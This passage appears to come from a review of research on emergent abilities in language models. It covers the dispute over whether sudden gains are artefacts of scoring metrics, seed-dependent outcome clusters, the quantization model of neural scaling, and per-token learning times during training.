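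She and others make a more ambitious case in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI. They propose three signs that researchers are starting to understand training: predicting a model's properties before training ends, correcting a run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want. Researchers already routinely predict the loss, but not most abilities. The paper adds that none of these signs would be enough without an explanation, since someone could predict a property by fitting a curve or find a good procedure by trying many.

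The main obstacle is access to suitable models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that researchers can seldom compare several training runs of a large model. According to notes on a podcast interview with her, *The Information Bottleneck* (2026), she warns that a behaviour seen in only one run may be an accident of its seed. The BERT study used three seeds per condition, which was enough to rule out the most obvious accidents but not to measure precisely how much the results vary from run to run.

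## The dispute over whether sudden gains come from the metric, 2022 to 2026

Chen and colleagues rechecked their two breaks in BERT with continuous scores to guard against an objection that other researchers had raised a few months earlier. The objection was that an ability can seem to arrive suddenly because researchers score it harshly, even though the model is improving steadily. The dispute began over jumps between models of different sizes, but it also matters for jumps during training because researchers often use the same scores for both.

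### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend in smaller models. Wei and colleagues mostly measured a model's scale by the computation used to train it, which tends to grow with the number of parameters.

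Many of Wei and colleagues' examples are few-shot tasks. On a set of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues also labelled as emergent 67 of the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests. Two of the researchers judged the tasks by hand because "near-random" has no exact boundary.

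The size at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Better data or a different design may explain the difference. It can also be hard to know whether a failing model needs a new design or just more scale. GPT-3 failed at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the major changes they had proposed.

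### A smooth loss and an all-or-nothing score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way researchers score answers can make steady progress look both sudden and unpredictable. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

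| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The second column looks like an ability that is absent in the first model and nearly perfect in the last. The third column shows the errors falling throughout, with the first halving already complete when the whole-answer score is only 0.11. The loss column assumes that the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. In that case, for an answer of L tokens,

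chance of a fully correct answer = e^(−L × loss per token)

so a loss that falls smoothly with model size can produce a score that stays near zero and then shoots up.

A small test makes this worse. On a 100-question test, a model that answers 0.6 percent of questions correctly will score zero more than half the time. On a 10,000-question test, it should get about 60 right, which would show that it has some ability.

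Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. As the models got larger, accuracy on the longer answers jumped, but the number of token corrections needed to fix an answer fell smoothly. On a larger set of test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

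The researchers then produced jumps of their own in small networks that compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, a sudden "ability" to rebuild images appeared. The experiment shows convincingly that the choice of score can create a jump, but not how many of the reported jumps arose that way.

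Schaeffer and colleagues examined published BIG-Bench results. More than 92 percent of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent on the benchmark appeared under one of two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only for ranking the correct option first. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each score, because two very common scores would account for most examples even if scoring had nothing to do with the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct test, using LaMDA's outputs on tasks where its multiple-choice score had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

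### What the objection does not cover

The metric argument is about how a score can jump when the loss it is derived from changes smoothly, so it can't by itself explain a sudden drop in the loss. The loss on a token is continuous, with no cutoff that could turn a small change in the model into a large change in the curve. The drops that accompanied induction heads and syntactic attention were in the loss itself. A drop in the loss may still mislead for other reasons, such as a cut in the learning rate or a logarithmic axis.

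With some models, a continuous score can also change quickly. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, accepted the argument about multistep tasks but said that jumps also occur in single-step predictions and under continuous metrics.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the choice of score in 2022. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved with size even among models whose accuracy was near chance, which supports the objection. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve had an "elbow" where accuracy began to rise, so the loss did not improve at a steady rate. They also tried scores that give partial credit on three written tasks, and the jumps remained.

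On the three multiple-choice tasks, the log probabilities of the right and wrong options at first rose together as model size increased. Larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, which lowered the loss without helping them distinguish right options from wrong ones. The log probabilities of the right and wrong options diverged only at the size where accuracy rose substantially.

A smoother score may improve for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. A model that picks one of four options at random, giving it a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, has an average loss of about 3.46. A model that gives every option 25 percent has a loss of 1.39, though it knows no more of the answers. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make the same point about the Brier score, where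 lower is better. A model that always puts all its probability on the first of four options scores 1.5 on average, while one that spreads it evenly scores 0.75. They suspect that only the largest LaMDA model did better than such uninformed guessing on the four tasks Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. They had to guess how the published scores had been scaled, so this criticism is plausible but not certain.

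Researchers also disagree about which score matters. Quanta Magazine reports Wei's view that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. Exact accuracy is worth reporting, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to most people, but a jump in it is poor evidence about how a model learned, because the model may just have made the last of many small improvements. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told the magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because the Stanford team did not explain how to tell in advance which scores will jump, or when.

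Some abilities require a minimum model size regardless of the metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Wei and colleagues had suggested a similar requirement for reasoning that takes several steps in sequence. Such a threshold in size doesn't show whether a network with enough layers learns the task suddenly or gradually.

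### Plotting abilities against loss

Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. An ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower pretraining loss have it. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Wei and colleagues had already plotted MMLU scores against a measure of how well models predict Wikipedia text, but for the models they compared, the curves were similar whichever quantity they plotted the scores against.

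Du and colleagues trained each of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested their checkpoints on 12 sets of questions. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens. Models with the same loss generally had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one.

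On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, all three large models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These tests were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. The two exams have the same multiple-choice format as RACE, a reading test on which scores rose from the start, so the format alone doesn't explain the delay. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are harder.

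A threshold in the loss becomes a threshold in size when every model trains on the same amount of text. For instance, suppose the loss is 1.7 plus a gap that shrinks as the model grows:

loss = 1.7 + (1 billion / N)^0.3

where N is the number of parameters. The loss is 2.7 at one billion parameters and reaches 2.2 at about ten billion. Every model below ten billion will then seem to lack the ability, although some might gain it with more training.

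To answer the metric objection, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The probability began to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but did not beat the 0.75 that uninformed guessing would score until the loss fell below the threshold. So the flat stretch on these exams does not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

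But their evidence shows that scores begin to climb gradually below a loss of 2.2, rather than jump, and late in training the loss itself falls slowly. The checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart, too far to show a rapid change. The threshold also rests on only three training runs with the same mixture of text, because none of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on the four tests. The 2.2 threshold would not apply to other models, since loss depends on the text and on how the software splits it into tokens. Results from Pythia models supported the general link between loss and performance, but those models were too weak on MMLU and the mathematics problems to test the threshold.

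### Two outcomes at the same size

Most plots of performance against model size use only one training run per model. Zhao and colleagues, who found that success can depend on the random seed, trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so a network had to learn a method that works on longer numbers. Having the networks write their answers in reverse order and giving them hints about which digits belonged together made this possible.

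At many network sizes, the runs formed two clusters, with one solving most of the longer problems and the other hardly any. When the researchers plotted performance against network size separately for each seed, some curves jumped suddenly and others were almost straight. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each point on such a curve is in effect a random draw from one cluster or the other.

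Suppose successful runs score 90 percent, failed runs score zero, and the share of successful runs rises from 40 to 60 percent between two model sizes. The average score rises from 36 to 54 percent, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90 percent. In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped in this way, while the average score, the share of successful runs and the accuracy of those runs mostly changed gradually.

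Zhao and colleagues then tested whether exact-match scoring had produced the clusters. They took the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged these values over all the answers. This score is a continuous counterpart to exact match, because one badly wrong token is enough to give an answer a bad score. An ordinary average over tokens would hide rare mistakes. The two clusters remained under the new score, so exact-match scoring had not created them.

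The researchers also found a real threshold in size. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. But success became the most common outcome only at larger sizes, so someone who trained a single network per size would probably overestimate the minimum size.

On a counting task with 250 runs per network size, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Among runs with at least 50 percent accuracy, the average kept improving, so the dip came from a fall in the number of successful runs.

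Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for MMLU the team imitated separate runs. They took Alibaba's trained Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training the whole model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 runs per mixture for some of the larger model's results.

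With the half-billion-parameter model, the outcome depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture:

| Share of MMLU questions | Outcome over the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | most score near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| over 20% | all around 25% or above |

A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached about 25 percent or more with a 10 percent share. The smaller model's two clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, and a statistical test put the chance of a single cluster looking so divided at less than one in a thousand. Among the weakest runs, clusters were visible in this loss that accuracy did not show. The ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so the split was specific to MMLU.

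However, guessing among four options gives 25 percent. The models in the lower cluster failed to give a valid answer at all, and much of the upper cluster had learned little more than to reply in the right format, which is a discrete but modest skill. The runs were also not independent, since they all began with the same pretrained weights in all the other layers. They show how the outcome varies when a model has to relearn something near its output. Models trained separately from the start might vary more, or in other ways.

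A third experiment avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch, with 80 seeds per condition, to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would begin with "Doesn't". The questions in the training data fitted both this rule and the correct one. Most six-layer networks applied the correct rule every time, but some always moved the first auxiliary verb. Scores for three-layer networks formed a single group around 70 percent. The split among six-layer networks again persisted when the researchers measured loss.

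Not every ability divides runs like this. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested how well small language models represent who did what to whom. They kept the main layers of each model fixed and trained a simple readout, along with the word embeddings, to find answers in a sentence. Using a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, they got these averages over five seeds:

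| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Score | Score with untrained layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 36.4 | 24.2 |
| 3.2 million | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| 18.9 million | 43.6 | 25.5 |
| 56.7 million | 44.7 | 26.1 |

The scores rise gradually, and the standard deviation between seeds is less than one point at every size. With only four sizes tested, a narrow jump between two of them remains possible, but the results don't resemble a split into success and failure.

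Zhao and colleagues' clusters show only how runs end. Two groups of runs could drift apart slowly throughout training and still finish far apart, so finding out whether a single network changes quickly requires following it over time.

### Random timing in the Pythia models

Baherwani and colleagues followed individual runs of the Pythia models. Besides continuing a string of digits, they tested whether a model could complete a word it had seen earlier, continue a numbered list, and finish a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. As with the digits, models learned these tasks at different times in different runs, and larger models learned them earlier on average. This could explain Zhao and colleagues' result, since a run counted as a failure may only have ended too soon.

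The researchers count an ability as gained at the first checkpoint where the correct next token is the model's top choice. To avoid testing all 154 checkpoints in a run, they repeatedly halved the range in which the change must lie. This works if the model keeps the ability once it gains it, and they report that it did.

The date of the sudden gain depends on a cutoff, because the right token may need only a tiny increase in probability to overtake its rival. But the token's probability also jumped, and the paper presents this as a reply to the objection that sudden gains come from the metric, since probability is continuous.

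The reply is only partly successful, because probability can hide steady progress much as exact-match accuracy does. If the loss on the correct token falls from 8 to 0 in even steps of 2, the token's probability goes through 0.0003, 0.002, 0.02, 0.14 and 1. Plotted on a linear scale, this looks nearly flat at first and then rises suddenly. A rise from 0.01 to 0.8 between two neighbouring checkpoints does mean that the loss fell by about 4.4, which is a large change. But the loss could have fallen a long way earlier without visibly changing the probability, so a plot of the loss would be a better test.

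After step 512, the saved Pythia checkpoints are about 1,000 steps apart, so they can't distinguish a switch that takes ten steps from a smooth rise that takes 900. Each interval covers roughly 2 billion tokens, or 0.7 percent of a full run, so a change that fits between two checkpoints is still fast compared with the whole run. The bump that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads lasted about 2.5 billion tokens in their larger models, which would be little more than one interval at this spacing.

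Baherwani and colleagues also used a single prompt for each main test, because different prompts for the same task switched at different times, which made the change harder to study. Suppose 100 prompts each switch within one interval, but the switches are spread evenly over 20,000 steps. Average accuracy would rise by 5 percentage points every 1,000 steps, so the general ability to copy strings would seem to have developed gradually even though each answer appeared suddenly.

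The better description depends on whether the prompts rely on the same mechanism. In the 410-million-parameter models, the researchers compared the 16 most important heads for different copying prompts. On average, 23 percent of the heads that appeared on at least one list appeared on all of them, compared with about 5 percent for heads chosen at random, so the mechanism is partly shared. The researchers suggest that a model may learn all at once how to copy, but learn at different times to recognise the situations that call for it.

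Copying attention patterns into the preceding checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance, which supports the idea that a specific piece was missing. In the sentence about John and Mary, for example, one head put much of its attention on "John" before the change and most of it on "Mary" afterwards. However, they chose the heads by how much each one affected the same prompt, which favours a large recovery. Comparing these with randomly chosen heads would help show how specific the effect is. They also acknowledge that the result concerns simple tasks in models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

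Models with 160 million parameters that first trained briefly on artificial sequences tended to learn to complete repeated words earlier in their language training than models without this preparation. They did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. The evidence is weak because there were only four seeds and the runs differed so much, but it suggests that when a jump happens depends on what the network already knows as well as on its size.

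### Which claims survive

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI quoted Schaeffer in 2023 as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, and explicitly leaves open that large language models may have emergent abilities. Its narrower claim, that exact-match scores and small tests can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, holds up well. This effect explains at least some of the best-known examples in arithmetic. Anyone who reports a jump in such a score should also report the loss on the correct answer and, for multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the wrong options.

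Two findings contradict the broader claim that a better score would make every jump disappear. Zhao and colleagues found separate clusters in the loss itself, and the bend in Du and colleagues' curves remained under two continuous scores. Zhao and colleagues also count the 8 percent of emergent BIG-Bench results that did not come from the two harshest scores as abilities that remain emergent, but this is weaker evidence because some of the other scores are also uneven.

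Some abilities are absent in small models and present in large ones, and a few tasks have been shown to need a minimum number of layers. But the size at which an ability appears varies with the data, the length of training and the random seed. The smallest network that can learn a task may be much smaller than the smallest one that usually learns it.

The claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable also needs qualifying. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the metric objection is really a challenge to this part of the original definition, since a smoother score can make an ability easier to forecast. If the outcome also depends on chance, the best forecast would be a probability of success, but estimating it takes many training runs, which nobody can afford for the largest models.

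Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a binary score but rises continuously under a finer one. It can under Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires only that small models lack the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested and illustrates the objection with a smooth loss curve. However, a smooth average can hide sudden gains on a few tokens.

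## Smooth loss as the sum of many small drops, 2023 to 2026

A language model's average loss usually follows a smooth power law, yet researchers keep finding sudden changes in particular abilities. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the smooth curve consists of sudden changes, most of them too small to see. They divided a network's knowledge and skills into discrete units called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. In an interview, *Eric Michaud on the Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud said only that it is "possible" for smooth loss curves to average over many small jumps. Simple arithmetic shows that this is possible, but it is harder to establish whether language models learn this way.

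### From discrete skills to a power law

Rank the quanta from the most to the least often needed, and suppose that the share of examples needing the k-th one is

p(k) = k^(−(1+a)) / Z

where a is a positive number and Z makes the shares add up to one. The network learns the quanta in this order. Michaud and colleagues also assume that each prediction depends on at most one quantum. They call such examples monogenic, by analogy with inherited conditions such as cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. In the simplest version, learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on every example that needs it. The reducible loss after K quanta is then proportional to the share of examples whose quantum the network still lacks:

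reducible loss ∝ (K+1)^(−(1+a)) + (K+2)^(−(1+a)) + …

This sum is smaller than the area under the curve x^(−(1+a)) to the right of K, which is K^(−a)/a. It is larger than the area to the right of K + 1, which is (K+1)^(−a)/a. The two areas are almost equal when K is large, so the loss falls in proportion to K^(−a).

With a = 0.5, the numbers are as follows:

| Quanta learned | Reducible loss left | Cut made by the latest quantum, as a share of the loss before it |
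|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.05% |

Every step in this model is a sudden drop, but the K-th removes only about a/K of the remaining loss. A plot would show a few clear steps at the start and then a smooth curve. Induction heads fit this pattern because they form early in training, and the average loss visibly drops as they do. The theory also explains why an ability can appear suddenly while the average loss hardly moves. If the ability depends on one rare quantum, it appears when the network learns that quantum.

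Turning this into a law about data or model size requires knowing how many quanta a network can learn with a given number of examples or parameters. Minniti and colleagues, whose 2026 work extends the theory, derive both cases. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, K is proportional to model size and the exponent stays at a. If the network must see a quantum a fixed number of times to learn it, the rarest quantum it can learn from D examples has p(K) proportional to 1/D. K then grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). For a = 0.5, the exponent is one third. The same exponent applies to training steps if every step uses new examples.

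Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy data sets. They then used the gradients of language models to sort the models' predictions into groups that might each reflect one skill. They tentatively found that how often the training text required these skills roughly followed a power law, with an exponent that matched the models' loss curves. The assumption that each example depends on one quantum is doubtful for language, because predicting a word often takes both grammar and factual knowledge. When an example needs several quanta, adding up separate drops no longer gives the total loss.

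### Skills that build on other skills

In the original theory, how often text calls for a skill determines when the network learns it. Minniti and colleagues add the skill's difficulty, which depends on what the network already knows. A network that can square numbers can compute x⁸ by squaring three times, which is probably much easier than learning x⁸ from nothing. Their formula for the time needed to learn a quantum is

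time ∝ κ / p

where p, the demand, is the share of examples that need the quantum, and κ is its conditional complexity. They define κ as the progress still needed to make the computation reliable, divided by how effectively the gradient moves the weights towards it. Suppose one skill has a demand of 0.10 and a complexity of 20, and another has a demand of 0.02 and a complexity of 1. Their times are 200 and 50, so the rarer skill comes first. If it then lowers the other skill's complexity to 5, that skill takes only another 50.

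This picture also suggests that the power law in p(k) might arise because there are a few widely used basic skills and many rarely used specialised ones. If each level of specialisation has twice as many skills as the one before, and each skill is needed about 2.3 times less often, then 1 + a = log 2.3 / log 2, so a is about 0.2. Minniti and colleagues built artificial tasks with this structure and trained networks of ten widths on them. The fitted exponents for model size were within 6 percent of the predicted ones. The exponents for the amount of data were off by 10 to 27 percent, and the slope changed within the fitted range. In one case, the predicted exponent was 0.25, but the fit gave 0.43 for the earlier half of the range and 0.12 for the later half. A straight line on logarithmic axes can therefore fit fairly well even when no single exponent holds throughout.

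Minniti and colleagues demonstrated hidden steps most clearly with 64 sparse parity tasks, each with two relevant bits. Some tasks came up much more often than others. The loss on each task collapsed at its own time, while the weighted average fell smoothly, with a transition 22.6 times as broad as the median task's. The loss generally collapsed earlier on more frequent tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. With other seeds or a different assignment of frequencies to tasks, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77. The experiment shows that sharp drops can add up to a smooth curve. But it used a kind of task that networks were already known to learn suddenly, so it provides little evidence about how common such drops are elsewhere.

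When a task needs two quanta, its loss should fall in two steps. Minniti and colleagues tested this with tasks that combined one private bit with a three-bit parity shared by several tasks. The answer was "no" only when both parts were 1. The lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits for a network that has learned neither part, 0.5 for one that has learned a single part, and 0 for one that has learned both. On the task they highlight, the network learned the private bit by about step 750, and its loss then stayed near 0.5 for roughly 10,000 steps before falling to zero. They point out that this match with the predicted losses does not prove that the network computed the two parts separately.

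The order in which a network learns tasks can also depend on how often each task appears in the data. In another experiment, some "child" tasks built on "parent" tasks. When the child tasks came up 1.1 times as often as their parents, the network never learned a child first in 96 comparisons. When they came up five times as often, it learned the child first in 73 of the 96, apparently by learning it directly instead of building on the parent.

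Minniti and colleagues also tried to recover quanta from an ordinary transformer that had learned to write out numbers in English. They estimated how much each stretch of training helped each prediction, and described the result with 13 units. Each unit either applied to a prediction or did not, and could only help. These units accounted for 45 to 53 percent of the variation, depending on the layer. The same number of unrestricted units accounted for 75 to 79 percent, so the all-or-nothing units missed much that graded ones could represent. Minniti and colleagues say it is unclear how far their picture extends to complex skills that may develop gradually.

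### The same curve without any jumps

A smooth power law doesn't require sudden learning at any level. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, which supports the quanta theory's starting assumption. But its model suggests that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel instead of finishing one before starting the next.

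Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, discusses a standard model in which the error on every component of a task shrinks exponentially from the first step, with neither a plateau nor a jump. The total error still follows a power law if the components' sizes and learning speeds do. To compare this with the quanta theory, take the earlier example with a = 0.5. In one version, the network learns skill k all at once at time k^1.5. In the other, the loss on skill k shrinks steadily as e^(−t/k^1.5). The reducible loss that remains is almost the same:

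| Time | Every skill jumps | Every skill improves gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| 31,600 | 2.4% | 2.2% |

Both totals fall with the same exponent, one third, so measuring it cannot distinguish the two versions. But the curves for individual skills would look different. In the gradual version, the loss on each skill falls fastest at the start, and the decline lasts longer for rarer skills. The thousandth skill takes a thousand times as long as the tenth to go from 90 to 10 percent of its starting loss. Finding out which version is closer to the truth requires tracking individual predictions.

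### Learning times of individual tokens

The largest study of this kind is *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, by a team mainly from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. The team trained more than 110 language models on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. For each token in a fixed set of held-out text, they fitted the loss at time t with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

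loss(t) = final level + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1. The learning time τ is the midpoint of the drop, Δ is its size, and λ is its sharpness. A token's loss takes about 4.4/λ units of time to go from 10 to 90 percent of the way down.

The experiments varied three things, and the largest model was not the one trained on the most text:

| What varied | Networks | Training text |
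|---|---|---|
| Training steps | one main model with 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models, from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens each |

Only the first experiment follows learning within one network. In the other two, each point on a token's curve comes from a separately trained model.

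The team considered whether the power law came from the training procedure as a whole, from every token's loss following its own power law, or from different tokens' losses dropping at different times. In the examples they show, the same token's loss fell at about the same time in three runs with different seeds. The individual curves typically stayed high, fell within a limited period and levelled off, so they did not look like power laws.

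To test the third explanation, the team measured how fast each token's loss was falling over time. When the loss follows a sigmoid, this rate is a single pulse centred on the token's learning time. They averaged the pulses of all the tokens to get a standard shape, then placed one copy at each token's learning time and added the copies up. The sum closely matched the slope of the total loss curve in all three experiments. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later.

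The models also learned tokens in a plausible order. On average, they learned tokens in books, papers and general web text first, then those in mathematics and factual material, and finally those in reasoning and code. They learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens they could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed hundreds.

### How much the sigmoid fits establish

The team checked the reconstruction on a model with 19 million parameters, using four combinations of training data and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). The reconstruction explained 95.5 to 98.8 percent of the variation in the slope of the loss, and the average pulse had nearly the same shape in every category of text. These results don't measure how well a sigmoid fits a typical token, because they describe sums and averages over many tokens, in which errors on individual tokens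 can cancel out.

A sigmoid can also fit learning that isn't sudden. If a token's loss falls in a straight line from 5 at the start of training to 1 at the end, a sigmoid with plateaus at 6 and 0 stays within about 0.15 of that line throughout. The fit would look good on noisy data and would put the token's learning time in the middle of the run. Only the width would reveal the problem, because the fitted transition would last 1.4 times as long as the run.

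The width of the transitions relative to the run is therefore crucial, but the paper leaves it unclear. It gives a median λ of 0.313, so a typical drop takes about 14 units of time, but it does not state the unit. The team says it uses the sigmoid as a simple tool for locating the main drop, and does not claim that tokens follow it exactly. A comparison with other curves, such as an exponential decline for each token, would have strengthened the evidence.

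One result does count against purely gradual learning. The team sorted the tokens of the 1.5-billion-parameter model into 40 groups by learning time, and the pulses of early and late groups had similar shapes and widths. If each token improved at its own constant rate, late tokens would have much broader pulses than early ones. Many of the example curves also have an initial plateau, which an exponential decline lacks, but the team picked these examples for their strong signal.

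The typical drop is also modest. The median Δ is 0.815, which means the probability of the correct token rises by a factor of about 2.3, for example from 10 to 23 percent.

Some tokens never have a clear drop. The team labels these "unlearned" but does not report what share of real text they make up. It gives better figures for an artificial task, in which small transformers computed sums and products modulo 23. Two runs of 400,000 steps used different mixtures of easy and hard problems. Of 10,000 test problems, 5,955 had a measurable learning time in both runs. The other 40 percent were learned too early to date or not at all in at least one run. The models learned the 5,955 problems in a similar order in both runs (correlation 0.87), though the order varied more among problems learned later.

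### Training on what the model is about to learn

The team then used learning times to change what a model trained on. They estimated the learning times of a billion tokens from one training run of a 290-million-parameter model, and ranked passages by the share of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then restarted from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest. The validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture, but the benefit may not last, because the training loss seemed to be heading for a higher final level. A second version, which kept adjusting the mixture during training, gave a lasting speed-up of about 12 percent over 5 billion tokens.

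In the arithmetic task, the most useful problems to add were those the earlier run had learned soon after the point where training resumed. Increasing the share of such problems in the training mixture by 10 percentage points made the network reach a target loss 2.3 times as fast when training resumed at step 100,000, and 5.6 times as fast at step 300,000. The individual drops came earlier but did not become steeper. The team also replaced the answers to some of the problems the earlier run had never learned with random wrong ones. This made almost no difference to the network's progress over the next 10,000 steps, so these problems were apparently no more useful with correct answers than with random wrong ones.

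These experiments show that a learning time measured in one run is informative about another. They are weaker evidence that learning is sudden, because training on passages whose loss is about to fall should help whether the fall takes a hundred steps or several thousand. In the version that kept adjusting the mixture, the team got the speed-up even though they predicted each passage's future loss with a smooth power law.

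### A common order of skills

If networks learn separate skills, different networks might learn them in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this shared order the implicit curriculum, because the training text isn't arranged in that order. They point out that the groups found by Michaud and colleagues' method often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise, so they wrote their own tests. These covered 53 simple tasks, such as translating a word or putting it in capitals, and 38 composite tasks, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals.

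Liu and colleagues tested ten language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each, and counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed level. With that level set at 80 percent, the rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the skills ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across the 45 pairs, with a mean of 0.81. The models generally learned copying first, then simple operations on text, then factual knowledge and translation, and finally arithmetic and multi-step reasoning. The order was similar even between models trained on quite different data.

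The result depends on the choice of threshold. When Liu and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, rather than a fixed level, the mean correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that a fixed level is better because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but it means the stable order reflects when models become competent at each skill, not when they improve at it most.

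In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned a composite task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 others, it learned the composite before one of the parts, and in three it learned the composite before both. Liu and colleagues could predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop by comparing the model's internal activity on that task with its activity on others. The predictions were much less accurate when the comparison included only simple tasks, so composite tasks seem to share something that their parts lack.

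### What an order can and cannot show

Skills can appear in a consistent order without any of them appearing suddenly. Wang points out that a task whose error falls along a smooth power law still crosses any given threshold at a definite time. The order in which two tasks cross can depend on the threshold the researcher chooses. Suppose the error after x units of training is x^(−1/2) on task A and ½x^(−1/4) on task B. With a threshold of 0.4, B crosses first, at x = 2.4 compared with 6.25 for A. With a threshold of 0.1, A crosses first, at x = 100 compared with 625 for B.

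Wang also reanalysed Liu and colleagues' published data, using four models from three families. If composite skills really build on their parts, models should agree especially well about which comes first, a composite task or one of its own parts. They did agree more often about such pairs than about pairs of unrelated simple tasks. But a composite task is usually harder than a simple one, so this comparison mixes dependence with difficulty. Wang therefore took each composite task in turn and compared its own parts with simple tasks that it does not use. The table gives the extra agreement between models, in percentage points, for two ways of dating a skill:

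| Date based on | Compared with pairs of unrelated simple tasks | Compared within the same composite task |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest improvement | +28 | −7 |
| Area under the accuracy curve | +13 | +3 |

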